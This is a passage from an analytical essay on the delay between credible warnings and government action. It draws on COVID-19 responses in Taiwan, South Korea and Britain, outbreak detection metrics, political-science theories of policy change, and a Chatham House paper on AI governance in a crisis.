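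South Korea relied on testing. On 27 January, when the country had four known cases, health officials met representatives of more than 20 medical companies at Seoul's main railway station, asked them for a test and promised to approve it quickly. A Reuters investigation, *How Korea trounced U.S. in race to test people for coronavirus* (2020), found that officials approved the first test a week later. In mid-February the virus spread through a large church congregation in the city of Daegu, and daily cases rose to about 900 by the end of the month. Because tests were already available, officials could find and isolate infected people. By mid-March South Korea had tested more than 290,000 people, while the United States, with over six times the population, had run about 60,000 tests. South Korea did not impose a national lockdown in 2020.

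Both governments took these measures before they had a disaster at home, which counts against the claim that governments act only after a trigger event. Harvard Gazette's *Experts urge global reform before deadlier pandemic emerges* (2021) reports the Independent Panel's conclusion that the pandemic was preventable, for which the Panel cited the low death tolls in several countries that acted immediately after the January declaration. The low tolls show that a government could act on the information available in January. It is less clear that every country could have done as well, since Taiwan is an island and South Korea's only land border is closed. Stopping the pandemic would also have required success nearly everywhere at once.

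### What Taiwan had learned from SARS

SARS reached Taiwan from China in 2003 and killed dozens of people. It spread so widely among staff and patients at one Taipei hospital that the authorities sealed the building with about a thousand people inside. Afterwards the government changed its laws and institutions. In 2004 it set up a command centre to coordinate ministries in an epidemic. It also stockpiled masks and planned how hospitals would isolate patients. The government activated the epidemic command system on 20 January 2020, before Taiwan had a confirmed COVID-19 case.

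Taiwan had also learned to distrust reassurance from Beijing, and because it is not a member of WHO, it could not count on WHO for information either. On 31 December its disease control agency wrote to WHO to ask about reports of at least seven cases of atypical pneumonia in Wuhan, and mentioned that the patients were in isolation. Taiwan later said that any expert would have taken this as a warning of person-to-person spread. WHO replied that the message did not mention it. Both statements are accurate, and the dispute shows how hard it can be to decide whether a message was a warning. In mid-January Taiwan sent two experts to Wuhan to find out more.

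In 2015, MERS, another coronavirus disease, infected 186 people in South Korea and killed 38. A shortage of tests made the outbreak harder to control, so the government then passed a law that allowed officials to approve tests quickly in an emergency.

The news from Wuhan sounded less believable in Britain than in Taiwan, whose last serious alarm had been real. SARS had hardly touched Britain, and the swine flu pandemic of 2009 had turned out much milder than officials feared, so the alarm over it seemed exaggerated. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry, a public inquiry under the former judge Heather Hallett, found that earlier experiences of infectious disease had made the prime minister, Boris Johnson, sceptical of the new threat.

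Recent experience of a disaster does not guarantee a quick response. By autumn 2020 Britain had been through a terrible first wave, and scientists had predicted a second. According to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 2 Report ‘In Brief’ summary*, the Welsh government received advice on 5 October that it needed further restrictions but did not start a two-week lockdown until 23 October. England locked down on 5 November, although the inquiry thought a short lockdown in late September or early October might have made that unnecessary. Scotland did better that autumn by acting quickly on local outbreaks. Taiwan had spent 17 years turning its experience into laws, stockpiles and a command centre, and these preparations seem to have mattered more than the memory itself.

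### February 2020 in Britain

The warning reached the British government's scientists quickly. *Core decision-making and political governance* (Hallett, 2025) dates the first precautionary meeting of the Scientific Advisory Group for Emergencies (SAGE) to 22 January, two days after China confirmed person-to-person spread. Most of the delay in government action came after that meeting.

In its executive summary, reprinted in East Devon Watch's *Covid Inquiry* (2025), the inquiry accepts that the scientific uncertainty in January was real. Nobody yet knew whether people without symptoms could pass on the virus. But it says that by the end of the month there were thousands of cases outside China and a few in Britain, and that it should have been clear the virus was a serious and immediate threat. (WHO's count outside China was then closer to a hundred, so the inquiry may have overstated how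 obvious the danger was.) Ministers also knew the reasonable worst case, in which the virus would infect up to 80% of the population and kill large numbers of people.

Hallett called February 2020 "a lost month". The Independent Panel had used the same phrase about the whole world in 2021, according to UN News' *Top COVID probe urges bold overhaul of pandemic prevention measures*. The World Socialist Web Site (2025), a severe critic of the British government, quotes the inquiry's finding that the cabinet did not meet between 14 and 25 February. COBR, the government's crisis committee, did not meet between 19 and 26 February. Schools and Parliament were on holiday, and the inquiry found no sign that Johnson received any significant briefing on the virus while he stayed at a country house. He first chaired COBR on 2 March. The governments of Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland, which run their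 own health services, were no faster. Ministers in Edinburgh and Belfast were still discussing the virus under "any other business" in late February.

The inquiry blames the delay on several things. Johnson was optimistic that the virus would come to nothing and had other priorities. Officials wrongly told him that Britain's pandemic plans were robust. Little testing was done, so the virus spread without appearing in the figures.

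UK ministers would have delayed restrictions in early March even if they had followed scientific advice. SAGE advised holding restrictions back until nearer the peak of the epidemic, partly to keep them short. The government's chief medical and scientific advisers also worried that people would tire of the rules. The inquiry found that "behavioural fatigue" had no basis in behavioural science. On 3 March the government published a plan to contain the virus and then slow it. Containment had already failed by then, when the country had 39 official cases.

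On 13 March SAGE concluded that there were several times more cases than it had thought, perhaps thousands of new ones a day. Its models indicated that the National Health Service (NHS) would be overwhelmed even if people with symptoms isolated and everyone else kept their distance. From 16 March the government asked people to avoid unnecessary contact and whole households to isolate if one member fell ill. Schools, pubs and restaurants closed from 20 March. By 23 March almost 300 people had died, more than a third of them in the previous two days, and London's intensive care units were within ten days of filling up. That evening Johnson ordered people to stay at home.

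Unlike the bank rescue in 2008, this response was not delayed by a lack of legal authority. Hallett's *Module 2 Report* says that the government relied on existing public health law, which let it act quickly. But no government in the UK had planned for a lockdown, so ministers had to work out what one should involve while the virus was spreading. The main delay was in believing that the worst case was becoming likely.

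The inquiry judged these events knowing how they ended, so hindsight probably influenced its conclusions somewhat. Its criticism of ministers is strongest for February and weakest for early March, when their own scientists were telling them to wait. Regular meetings, more tests and a draft plan for restrictions would have taken few resources in February, and ministers could have justified them without knowing that the worst case was coming.

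### What one week cost

An epidemic that doubles at a steady rate grows by a factor of

2^(*t* / *d*)

over *t* days, where *d* is the doubling time in days. If cases double every three days, a week multiplies them by 2^(7/3), or about 5. If they double every four days, a week multiplies them by about 3.4. SAGE estimated on 23 March that British cases were doubling every three to four days.

Deaths are a late signal of this growth. Suppose a hypothetical virus kills 1% of the people who catch it, three weeks after infection, and infections double every three days. The first death implies that about 100 people had caught the virus three weeks earlier. Infections have since doubled seven times, to about 12,800. A government that waits for ten deaths will wait another ten days and face about 128,000 infections. By the time the harm is visible enough to make action politically easy, the government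 has lost most of its chance to act with little disruption.

Real epidemics do not double so regularly, so researchers use models to estimate the effects of a delay. In *Differential effects of intervention timing on COVID-19 spread in the United States*, Pei, Kandula and Shaman (2020) modelled how the virus spread within and between more than 3,000 US counties. They used data on people's movements and fitted the model to reported cases and deaths up to 3 May 2020. Transmission fell from about 15 March, as people and governments responded. The researchers then reran the model with the same fall starting earlier. In the version they released that May, starting one week earlier would have prevented about 36,000 of the deaths reported by 3 May (55%), and starting two weeks earlier would have prevented about 54,000 (83%).

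*Key epidemiological drivers and impact of interventions in the 2020 SARS-CoV-2 epidemic* (Knock, Whittles and colleagues, 2021) provides the main estimate for England, using a model fitted to deaths, hospital admissions and test results in seven regions. The inquiry based its best-known finding on this paper and on evidence from its co-author Neil Ferguson of Imperial College London. It found that locking down a week earlier would have reduced deaths in England's first wave, up to 1 July 2020, by 48%. That is about 23,000 fewer deaths out of roughly 48,000.

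Other researchers modeled five-day shifts in the timing of measures. The review *Transmission dynamics model and the coronavirus disease 2019 epidemic* describes a model of China by Yang and colleagues, which produced 40,991 cases by the end of April if measures came five days earlier and 351,874 if they came five days later. For Germany, Dehning and colleagues estimated in *Inferring change points in the spread of COVID-19* that each infected person initially infected 0.41 others a day, while 12% of infected people recovered each day. Infections therefore grew by about 29% a day and doubled in under three days. The review reports that a five-day shift in this model changed total cases at least threefold.

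These results are easier to compare when converted to the effect of one week.

| Place | Estimate | Equivalent effect of one week's delay |
| --- | --- | --- |
| China (Lai and colleagues) | 66% fewer cases with one week less | Cases multiply by 2.9 |
| China (Yang and colleagues) | 8.6 times as many cases with ten days more | Cases multiply by 4.5 |
| Germany | At least 3 times as many cases with five days more | Cases multiply by at least 4.7 |
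| United States | 55% fewer deaths with one week less | Deaths multiply by 2.2 |
| England | 48% fewer deaths with one week less | Deaths multiply by 1.9 |

Estimates of the virus's weekly growth range from about twofold to about fivefold, so fivefold is better treated as the growth in a week when nothing slows the virus. Even at the low end, a week's delay roughly doubled the number of deaths.

All these models assume that people would have behaved the same way if the restrictions had come earlier, which is doubtful. By 16 March 2020, news from Italy had frightened many people, and they were ready to stay at home. A week earlier, when there had been fewer deaths, more people might have resisted the same instructions. The benefit of acting earlier could therefore be smaller than the modelled estimates.

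### The dispute over 23,000 deaths

The inquiry's executive summary said that modelling had "established" the 48% reduction. In February 2026 the UK's Office for Statistics Regulation objected in a letter, *Presentation of modelling in the Module 2 report*, that this wording overstated how certain the figure was. The regulator had also checked with Ferguson what the model had changed. The scenario had moved both the voluntary measures of 16 March and the lockdown of 23 March a week earlier, but the summary attributed the whole effect to the lockdown.

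In *Ben Connah to Ed Humpherson*, Connah, the inquiry's secretary, conceded that the word "established" was too definitive. The main report says only that an earlier lockdown "could have" led to 23,000 fewer deaths. Connah stood by the finding that the lockdown should have come a week earlier, saying it rested on all the evidence, not one model.

Wood and Wit (2021) rebuilt the model to test its assumptions in *Was R < 1 before the English lockdowns?* and concluded that the original was not a sound basis for estimating how many deaths a different lockdown date would have caused. An epidemic grows when *R*, the average number of people each infected person infects, is above one and shrinks when it is below one. Knock and colleagues had concluded that *R* was well above one just before the March lockdown and that only full lockdowns brought it below one. But their model let the trend in transmission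 change only on certain dates, mostly those of government announcements. Wood and Wit let transmission follow a smooth curve instead and corrected some of the assumed delays between infection and hospital. They found that *R* had probably fallen below one some days before the lockdown, because people had already changed their behaviour. They did not claim that lockdowns had no effect.

This is a serious objection to the claim that a stay-at-home order a week earlier would by itself have saved 23,000 people. It is a weaker objection to the claim that delay did harm. If voluntary caution and the advice of 16 March had already brought infections down, the same advice on 9 March could have brought them down sooner. The regulator found that the model was meant to estimate the effect of moving all the measures earlier together. The exact number deserves little confidence, but it is hard to doubt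 that earlier action would have saved lives when cases were doubling twice a week.

A broader criticism is that timing made no difference. UnHerd (2025) cites a review of many studies in which lockdowns reduced COVID deaths by only about 3% on average, and a comparison of countries which found that excess deaths were no lower where lockdowns came earlier. The 3% figure covers only the added effect of legal orders, which is small when people are already staying at home. The comparison of countries is harder to dismiss, but governments often locked down because their outbreaks looked bad, which can hide the benefit of acting early.

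Lockdowns also did harm. Wood, Wit and colleagues argue in *Some statistical aspects of the Covid-19 response* (2024) that public statistics tended to exaggerate the risk from the virus and understate the risks of the measures against it. Under the cost-loss rule, this is a reason for caution about lockdowns but hardly applies to testing and contact tracing in February.

The inquiry argued for earlier restrictions rather than more or longer lockdowns. Hallett said that if the restrictions of 16 March had come sooner, when there were fewer cases, the lockdown might have been shorter or "conceivably" unnecessary. At the least, ministers would have had time to see whether the milder measures were working, which they no longer had time to do by 23 March. Nobody can prove that milder steps would have been enough, but South Korea contained a large outbreak in February and March without a national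 lockdown. In Britain, the delay led to more deaths and a much more drastic eventual response.

### From the first news to the lockdown

The best date for the credible warning in Britain is 30 January. By then WHO had declared an emergency, person-to-person spread was certain, and, in the inquiry's view, the danger should have been clear. The announcement of 31 December justified checks on flights but little more. The usual date for decisive action is the lockdown of 23 March, though Wood and Wit's analysis supports 16 March.

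A trigger event is harder to identify because the British government acted before most of the deaths. SAGE's conclusions of 13 March are the closest equivalent, since any government would have found it hard to ignore a forecast that hospitals would be overwhelmed within weeks.

| Start of the count | Days to the US national emergency, 13 March | Days to the UK advice, 16 March | Days to the UK lockdown, 23 March | Share of the time to the UK lockdown that came after 13 March |
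| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wuhan announcement, 31 December | 73 | 76 | 83 | 12% |
| Person-to-person spread confirmed, 20 January | 53 | 56 | 63 | 16% |
| WHO emergency, 30 January | 43 | 46 | 53 | 19% |

For Britain, the central estimate of the time from warning to action is 53 days, with a range of 46 to 83, and the time from trigger to action is 10 days. If the trigger was Italy's national lockdown on 9 March, the time from trigger to action is 14 days, or 26% of the total. The central estimate of that share was under 3% for September 11 and the financial crisis. The pandemic therefore fits the claim less well, although most of the delay still came before the trigger.

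The whole delay was also far shorter than the 235 days before the war orders of 2001 or the 1,144 days before the bank rescue. Governments seem to act faster when a danger develops faster, which suggests that they could have avoided some of the delay in the slower crises. Even so, the British government responded too slowly to keep up with the spread of the virus.

The final burst of action, from 13 to 23 March, took up only a fifth of the delay, but more people probably caught the virus in those ten days than in all the weeks before. If cases had doubled every three days throughout, they would have grown tenfold. Voluntary caution and the advice of 16 March kept the real increase below that.

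## Why the wait is long and the final response short

Ordinary disease outbreaks are better evidence of where delays usually occur than September 11, the 2008 crisis and COVID-19, which are a poor sample because people remember them for the warnings that failed. Ordinary outbreaks happen constantly, most stay small, and health agencies record the date of each step.

### Noticing an outbreak and reporting it

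*Global capacity for emerging infectious disease detection* (Chan, Brewer and colleagues, 2010) measured the delays in 281 outbreaks that WHO reported between 1996 and 2009. The median time from the first known illness was 23 days until the outbreak was discovered and 32 days until the public heard about it. In a comment published with MDedge's *Widespread infection outbreaks pose biggest detection challenge*, one of the researchers said the median time to discovery fell from 30 days in 1996 to 14 days in 2008, but cautioned that nobody had evidence that faster detection led to better outcomes.

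Sometimes an earlier alert clearly wouldn't have made a difference. *Did Advances in Global Surveillance and Notification Systems Make a Difference*, a study of the 2009 flu pandemic, estimates that more urgent testing in California might have brought the global alert forward by about a week, to 18 April. By then the virus had spread through Mexico and the United States.

Kluberg, Mekaru and colleagues (2016), in *Global Capacity for Emerging Infectious Disease Detection, 1996–2014*, extended the data to 347 outbreaks. The median delay was 20 days to discovery, 32 to a public announcement, 36 to laboratory confirmation and 49 to a WHO report. Announcements sped up less than discovery did. The chance of an undiscovered outbreak being discovered on any given day rose by about 5.5% a year, while the daily chance of a first public announcement rose by only 2.5% a year. Kluberg and colleagues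 say that before announcing an outbreak, officials have to recognise that it is serious, be willing to expose it, and believe that doing so will help. So even at this early stage, some of the delay comes from officials' reluctance to announce outbreaks they already know about.

In 2021 Tom Frieden, a former director of the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and colleagues proposed the 7-1-7 target for these stages. Under it, a health system should detect an outbreak within seven days of its start, notify the responsible authority within one more day, and complete seven early response actions within seven days after that. According to Devpolicy's *Stronger outbreak responses in the Pacific start with locally embedded knowledge*, earlier schemes measured whether a country had a laboratory or a surveillance system, not how quickly it dealt with its last outbreak.

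Bochner, Makumbi and colleagues applied the target to 41 events in Brazil, Ethiopia, Liberia, Nigeria and Uganda (*Implementation of the 7-1-7 target for detection, notification, and response*, 2023). The sample was not random, because national officials chose the events to represent the risks their countries faced. More recent figures are available for Thailand (Watakulsin, Jitpeera and colleagues, *Implementation of 7-1-7 for improving timeliness in outbreak detection and response*, 2026) and Liberia (Jetoh, Yeabah and colleagues, *Adoption and use of the 7-1-7 timeliness metrics for detection*, 2026), and in the pooled data from the 7-1-7 Alliance (*7-1-7 data insights*, 2026).

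| Sample | Events | Detected in 7 days | Notified in 1 day | Early response complete in 7 days | Met all three |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Five countries, 2018–22 | 41 | 54% | 71% | 49% | 27% |
| Thailand, January 2024 to June 2025 | 1,435 | 85% | 73% | 83% | 50% |
| Liberia, January 2024 to June 2025 | 134 | 71% | 98% | 59% | 43% |
| Vaccine-preventable diseases, 12 countries | 109 | 73% | 78% | 39% | 23% |
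| Other outbreaks, 20 countries | 484 | not given | not given | 60% | 40% |

Officials met most of the individual targets in more than half of events, but they met all three in at most half. If success at each step in Thailand were independent of success at the others, officials would have met all three targets in 0.85 × 0.73 × 0.83 = 52% of events, close to the actual 50%.

The true rates are probably lower, because records are often incomplete and badly handled outbreaks seem more likely to have gaps in theirs. The Thai study included events if the records gave at least one of the three intervals, and *Adoption and use of the 7-1-7 metrics for effective detection*, a study of Cambodia, had usable dates for only 58 of 134 events. The 7-1-7 Alliance also exists to promote the target.

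The seven response actions include sending investigators, confirming the disease in a laboratory and setting up a way to coordinate, so they are closer to first measures than to decisive action. In the five-country sample, officials started at least one within a day in 80% of events, but finishing all seven took a median of eight days, and in one case 72. Britain followed a similar pattern on a larger scale when it began monitoring flights from Wuhan two months before its lockdown.

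Even so, these stages are short. The medians in the five-country sample were six days to detect, less than one to notify and eight to complete the response. Moussana, Diallo and colleagues (2026), in *Timeliness of the outbreak surveillance and response process*, studied 83 African outbreaks from 2024 and found medians of four days to detect, less than one to notify and one to begin responding. Adding two weeks to the start of the 53 days before the British lockdown, or the 1,144 before the bank rescue, would not change the picture much. (Detecting a dangerous trend in mortgage lending can take much longer than detecting measles, of course.)

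### Rules in place of judgement

Outbreaks get a fast response partly because nobody has to argue for one first. In Liberia, a single confirmed case of mpox or Lassa fever is enough to start a response, while measles requires three. Thai law requires health workers to report thirteen especially dangerous diseases within three hours and investigate them within twelve. For those diseases, officials met the notification target in 95% of events and the response target in 99%, both well above the national averages. They met the detection target in only 71%, which is below average. A legal deadline can only speed up what people do after they notice an outbreak.

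Officials would probably hurry over plague or Ebola even without a law, so the comparison isn't clean. But having a remedy is evidently not enough. Vaccine-preventable outbreaks had the slowest responses in the pooled data, which the 7-1-7 Alliance blames on slow laboratories, slow approval of emergency money and routine immunisation programmes often running the response separately from emergency teams. Coordination problems caused delay in nearly two-thirds of cholera responses, according to another of the Alliance's *7-1-7 data insights*. Familiarity with the hazard helps. The Alliance's *How 7-1-7 adoption is shaping outbreak performance in five countries* (2026) reports that Zambia met the full target in 60% of its cholera events but only 33% of those involving mpox and unfamiliar hazards, though from just 35 outbreaks.

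Rules like Liberia's work because a laboratory can confirm the danger. A 2026 outbreak of Bundibugyo virus, a species of Ebola, showed how important that confirmation is. An infected traveller from the Democratic Republic of the Congo entered Uganda on 8 May. Ugandan officials learned of the case on 14 May, notified the health authorities the same day and completed the early response two days later. *Early Action Review of Detection, Notification, and Response Timeliness* (Kayiwa, Bbuye and colleagues, 2026) credits the response teams, laboratories and emergency stocks that Uganda had built up over nearly two decades of similar outbreaks. Uganda had recorded 20 cases by July, and only five of those people were infected inside the country.

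Across the border, the same virus had been spreading for at least a month and a half before anyone identified it. Samples taken on 5 May tested negative because the provincial laboratory's standard test could not detect that species. *Regional signals preceding the 2026 Bundibugyo virus disease outbreak* (Bhadelia, Gikandi and Lassmann, 2026) lists four other suspicious illnesses or clusters in the region that March and April. In each, early tests were negative and nobody publicly reported a cause. The four may have been unrelated to the outbreak, and the region often has undiagnosed clusters. By 22 August the Democratic Republic of the Congo had 5,514 confirmed cases and 2,642 deaths, according to ESCMID's *Day-100 update Bundibugyo virus disease outbreak* (2026).

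Uganda had advantages besides preparation. It had informal notice of suspected cases across the border, it was not fighting a war in the affected area, and its response time is counted from when the traveller crossed the border, not from the start of the outbreak. Still, the response took two days because the teams and procedures already existed.

### Getting leaders to believe a warning

Most warnings about wars, banks or new technologies can't be confirmed by anything like a laboratory test, so governments have to be persuaded. In a 1997 paper published by a Carnegie commission, the political scientist Alexander George and the commission's director, Jane Holl, thought preventive diplomacy usually failed at this stage. Governments often had timely warning of civil wars and humanitarian disasters, but they ignored the developing crisis or watched it passively until it became violent.

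George and Holl explained the delay mostly by the position leaders are in, rather than by stupidity or indifference. An early warning is ambiguous, and it competes with many others for attention and money. A leader who accepts the warning also has to decide what to do about it, and because the choices may all be expensive, risky or unpopular, it is more comfortable to ask for better information.

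The stages of the delay affect one another. Officials who can see no acceptable response have a reason to doubt the warning, so a problem at the authorisation stage can look like one at the belief stage. Having a response ready can also make a warning easier to believe. Taiwan had a command centre, a stock of masks and a legal framework before 2020, so its leaders could believe the news from Wuhan without having to improvise a policy.

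George and Holl recommended treating an ambiguous warning as a reason for small steps, such as gathering more information, reviewing commitments and preparing options. The cost-loss rule supports this advice.

Christoph Meyer and colleagues put more of the responsibility on the people who give warnings. In *Recasting the Warning–Response Problem* (2010) and the later book *Warning about War* (Meyer, De Franco and Otto, 2019), they treat a warning as an attempt at persuasion and conclude that its success depends heavily on who gives it. Officials listen to people they know and whose judgement has been good before, and they discount campaigners and aid organisations they suspect of exaggerating to win attention. A warning also does better if it is clear about the consequences, arrives when the recipient can still change something, and includes a realistic proposal for action.

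On 11 January 1994, General Roméo Dallaire, who commanded the United Nations peacekeepers in Rwanda, cabled headquarters in New York that an informant had described preparations to kill Tutsi on a large scale. The subject line was "Request for protection for informant", and in the cable Dallaire said he planned to raid an arms cache. Headquarters replied that the raid went beyond the mission's mandate. The genocide began 86 days later. The cable warned of mass killing, but its subject line and plan concerned an informant and a raid, and officials dealt with those.

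A well-written warning does not guarantee a fast response. Clarke's memo of January 2001 was urgent, came from the responsible official and asked for particular decisions, but the principals still took 222 days to meet. Meyer and his colleagues also worked mainly from case studies of conflicts, where it is hard to tell whether a warning failed because it was badly written or because the recipient did not want to hear it. Their work is most useful for its advice to people giving warnings, since they can't choose who reads a warning and can only change what it says.

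### What voters reward

Elected leaders have another reason to wait, which Andrew Healy and Neil Malhotra measured in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (2009). They combined presidential election results from more than 3,000 American counties between 1988 and 2004 with records of storm and flood damage and of federal spending, both on relief after disasters and on projects to reduce damage from future ones.

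Healy and Malhotra found that the president's party gained votes at the next election where relief spending rose, but that preparedness spending had no detectable effect on the vote. They also compared preparedness spending with later damage and estimated that each dollar prevented about $15 of future losses. Even so, the federal government spent roughly $3 billion a year on relief and $200 million on preparedness.

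On those figures, a president who moved $10 million from relief to preparedness would save the country about $150 million but probably lose some votes. Most of the savings would come after the next election, and nobody would know which houses the spending had kept from flooding.

The $15 estimate is less secure than the finding about votes. Counties that apply for preparedness money may be better at protecting themselves in other ways, which would make the spending look more effective than it is. The estimate is also an average for American storms and floods, so it is weak evidence of the return on preparing for a pandemic or a banking crisis.

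Voters may not be as foolish as the paper's title suggests. They can see a flood and a relief cheque, but they cannot easily tell a useful flood barrier from a favour to a local builder. Whether voters are foolish or lack information, politicians have the same incentive to favour relief over prevention. That incentive does not explain every delay, since the British scientists who advised waiting in early March 2020 did not face election. Elected governments also sometimes pay for preparation, as Taiwan's did for 17 years after voters there had lived through SARS.

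### Long stability and sudden change

These pressures explain why governments wait, but not why they then do so much at once. Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones offered an explanation in *Agendas and Instability in American Politics* (1993). They borrowed the term "punctuated equilibrium" from evolutionary biology, where it describes species that change little for long periods and then change quickly.

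In their account, a president or legislature can deal seriously with only a few issues at a time and leaves the rest to specialists, agencies and interest groups. These groups mostly agree with one another and absorb small complaints without changing policy much, so problems can grow for years. When an issue finally reaches the president or legislature, new people get involved, newspapers cover it, and politicians compete to respond. This draws still more attention, and policy changes a lot in a short time.

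Yearly changes in American budgets fit the theory. Baumgartner, Jones and others found far more tiny and enormous changes, and fewer moderate ones, than a bell curve would contain. If governments adjusted smoothly to new information, the changes would roughly follow that curve. In *Policy Punctuations in American Political Institutions* (2003), Jones, Tracy Sulkin and Heather Larsen compared different stages of government and found that the pattern was more extreme where action required more agreement. Congressional hearings, which are easy to hold, changed more smoothly than budgets did. This is good evidence that obstacles to authorisation produce both the long wait and the size of the burst.

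A sudden change doesn't always need a disaster, though. Baumgartner and Jones found that American opinion and congressional attention had turned against nuclear power years before the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979. The theory also can't predict when a particular policy will change. It leads us to expect a long wait and then a sudden change, and almost any date for that change would fit the theory.

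John Kingdon's *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984) helps explain the jump from delay to action. Kingdon conducted 247 interviews with officials, lobbyists and researchers in Washington in the late 1970s about health and transport policy. He described three mostly separate processes: people notice problems, specialists develop proposals, and the political mood changes with elections and events. A "policy window" opens when a problem becomes pressing or politics shifts, and usually closes soon because attention moves on or people feel they have dealt with the problem.

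Few people can develop a good proposal while a policy window is open, so the proposals that succeed tend to be old. Specialists often have a solution first and wait for a problem to attach it to. In 2001, the plan for Afghanistan drew on one the Pentagon had begun ten months before the attacks, and in 2008 the bank rescue drew on a memo that was several months old. Counting from the trigger event therefore makes such responses look faster than they were, since people had done much of the work during the wait. In March 2020, Britain had no lockdown plan to draw on.

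### The time left once harm is visible

Suppose that harm doubles every *d* days and that a government acts only when it reaches a visible level *V*. Let *C* be the level at which it becomes a catastrophe. After *t* days, harm has grown from *V* to *V* × 2^(*t* / *d*). Setting this equal to *C* and solving for *t* gives the time left when the government starts to act:

time left = *d* × log₂(*C* / *V*)

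The logarithm counts the doublings between the visible level and the catastrophic one. If *C* is 32 times *V*, there are five.

Confirmed Bundibugyo cases in the Democratic Republic of the Congo rose from 896 on 17 June 2026 to 5,514 on 22 August, doubling about every 25 days. Early COVID-19 cases could double every three days. If a government acts at 1,000 cases and faces catastrophe at 32,000 (both numbers are invented), it has about 125 days to respond at the first rate and 15 at the second.

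| Interval | Doubling every 25 days | Doubling every 3 days |
| --- | --- | --- |
| From 1 case to 1,000, when the government acts | 249 days | 30 days |
| From 1,000 cases to 32,000 | 125 days | 15 days |
| From 100 cases to 32,000, if the government acts ten times earlier | 208 days | 25 days |

The wait takes up two-thirds of the time for both diseases, but only the slower one leaves months to respond. Acting when the harm is a tenth as large means acting 3.3 doublings earlier, which is 83 days for the slow disease and 10 for the fast one. If a measure takes 30 days to work, a government facing the slow disease can start at 1,000 cases and finish with three months to spare. Against the fast disease, it would have to start at about 31 cases, when the outbreak is hardly visible.

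Visible harm also tends to lag behind real harm, which shortens the time left to act. If the government sees cases 21 days after infection, the slow disease still leaves it 104 days. The fast disease allowed only 15 days before the lag, so infections pass the catastrophic level six days before the government sees its thousandth case.

The model leaves a lot out. Growth slows when people become frightened, and the visible level depends on politics as much as arithmetic. Ten deaths at home count for more than a thousand abroad, and Taiwan acted before it had a single confirmed case. Some harm also doesn't double. On September 11 the first visible harm from the plot was already the catastrophe, so *C* / *V* was 1, its logarithm was 0, and there was no time left.

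### What a crisis makes possible

Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) applied ideas like Kingdon's to artificial intelligence in *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, a March paper from the London think tank Chatham House. They argue that binding international rules on AI are nearly impossible at present because the United States and China each put national advantage first, but that a serious AI crisis might briefly change this. In their view, crises "compress decision timelines, weaken vetoes" and make cooperation look necessary. They want governments to be ready to use such a crisis, though they do not want one to happen.

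The paper examines the financial crisis, COVID-19 and WannaCry, a ransomware attack that infected more than 200,000 computers in a day in May 2017. For each, Chatham House asks how people framed the event, who had authority, whether there were established ways to act, and whether the main participants had reasons to cooperate. It concludes that emergencies speed up the use of existing laws, forums and procedures but rarely create new ones from nothing.

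The claim about existing institutions is the stronger of the two. In September 2008, the Fed and the Treasury took one to four days to act within their existing powers. The 1986 Chernobyl accident, another of the paper's examples, also supports the claim. Within five months, states had adopted treaties on reporting nuclear accidents and on helping one another afterwards, subjects on which the International Atomic Energy Agency had already published guidelines. They did not adopt a treaty on the safety of nuclear power stations until 1994. Governments do create new institutions after disasters, such as the US Department of Homeland Security, but that opened in 2003, long after the fast action of 2001.

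Vetoes weaken less reliably. Two weeks after Lehman failed, the House of Representatives still voted down the bank rescue and took another four days to pass it, so even a weakened veto cost time during a panic. International vetoes seem harder to overcome. WHO's members adopted a pandemic agreement only in May 2025, more than five years after the emergency began, and Chatham House notes that important parts of it are missing or not binding.

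The paper is less convincing about which crises lead to lasting reform. It says the response in 2008 succeeded because the harm hit all the major economies, the institutions already existed, the causes were clear and authority was concentrated. With only one clear international success, the paper cannot show which of these four conditions mattered. COVID-19 also harmed every major power, so shared harm alone does not explain the success. The causes in 2008 were also less clear at the time than the paper suggests, since the Treasury did not foresee the run on money market funds and changed its rescue plan within days of getting the money. Chatham House says it chose its cases to illustrate different responses and did not attempt a full survey.

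Wilkinson and colleagues recommend preparing treaty texts that governments could adopt quickly, giving national AI safety institutes formal crisis powers with pre-agreed triggers, and building technical means to shut models down. These measures would shorten authorisation and execution, much like Liberia's rule about a single case of Lassa fever. They would do less to speed up belief, because someone would still have to decide that the trigger conditions had been met.

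Governments would have to do this work before the crisis, when voters give them little credit for it and other issues have their attention. Some of it can be done with little credit or attention. For example, two Treasury officials wrote the bank rescue memo in a few weeks in the spring of 2008, without a vote in Congress. Giving an agency the power to shut down a company's model is a much bigger step, and the companies and governments that object to binding rules now would probably object to that too.

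## Cases that do not fit: early action, false alarms and crises lasting hours

September 11, the 2008 crisis and COVID-19 show that governments can wait a long time after a warning, but not that they usually do. Few people write histories of banks that never got into trouble, and a prevented disaster leaves little record beyond the spending and, sometimes, complaints that officials wasted the money.

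### What a list of disasters leaves out

Suppose two invented governments each receive 100 credible warnings, 20 of them about real dangers. One government is responsive and the other is slow.

| | Responsive government | Slow government |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Real dangers it averts by acting early | 15 | 2 |
| Disasters that follow a warning it ignored | 5 | 18 |
| False alarms | 80 | 80 |
| Share of real dangers on which it acts in time | 75% | 10% |
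| Share of its disasters in which it had ignored a warning | 100% | 100% |

A historian who studies only the disasters gets the figures in the last row, which are the same for both governments. To tell the governments apart, the historian would also need to study the dangers that never became disasters. The political scientist Barbara Geddes described the general problem in *How the Cases You Choose Affect the Answers You Get* (1990). Studies of fast-growing East Asian economies had linked their growth to governments that kept unions weak, but Geddes found little sign of the link after adding other developing countries.

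A fair sample would start from warnings instead of disasters, and would include warnings that were followed by no disaster. A researcher might take every red warning a weather service issued over ten years, or every item in the President's Daily Brief that predicted an attack, and record what the recipient did and what happened next. Ideally, the people judging how clear each warning was would not know the outcome, to avoid hindsight bias. The outbreak records behind the 7-1-7 target are fairly close to such a sample, but they begin with real outbreaks and so omit most false alarms. No such sample seems to exist for warnings to heads of government, and many of the necessary documents are secret.

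Counterexamples can show that early action happens and under what conditions, but we can't learn how common they are by searching for them.

### The millennium alert

On 30 November 1999 Jordanian intelligence intercepted a call in which an ally of bin Laden told an extremist in Jordan that "the time for training is over". Jordanian police arrested the extremist and 15 others. They had been planning to attack a hotel, border crossings and Christian holy sites full of tourists, and searches turned up 71 drums of acid for making bombs. The 9/11 Commission's *From Threat to Threat* (2004) reports that on 4 December Richard Clarke wrote to Sandy Berger, the national security adviser, that the government might need to make decisions "NOW". The Principals Committee met on the night of 8 December, eight days after the intercept. In 2001 the committee met 222 days after Clarke asked it to.

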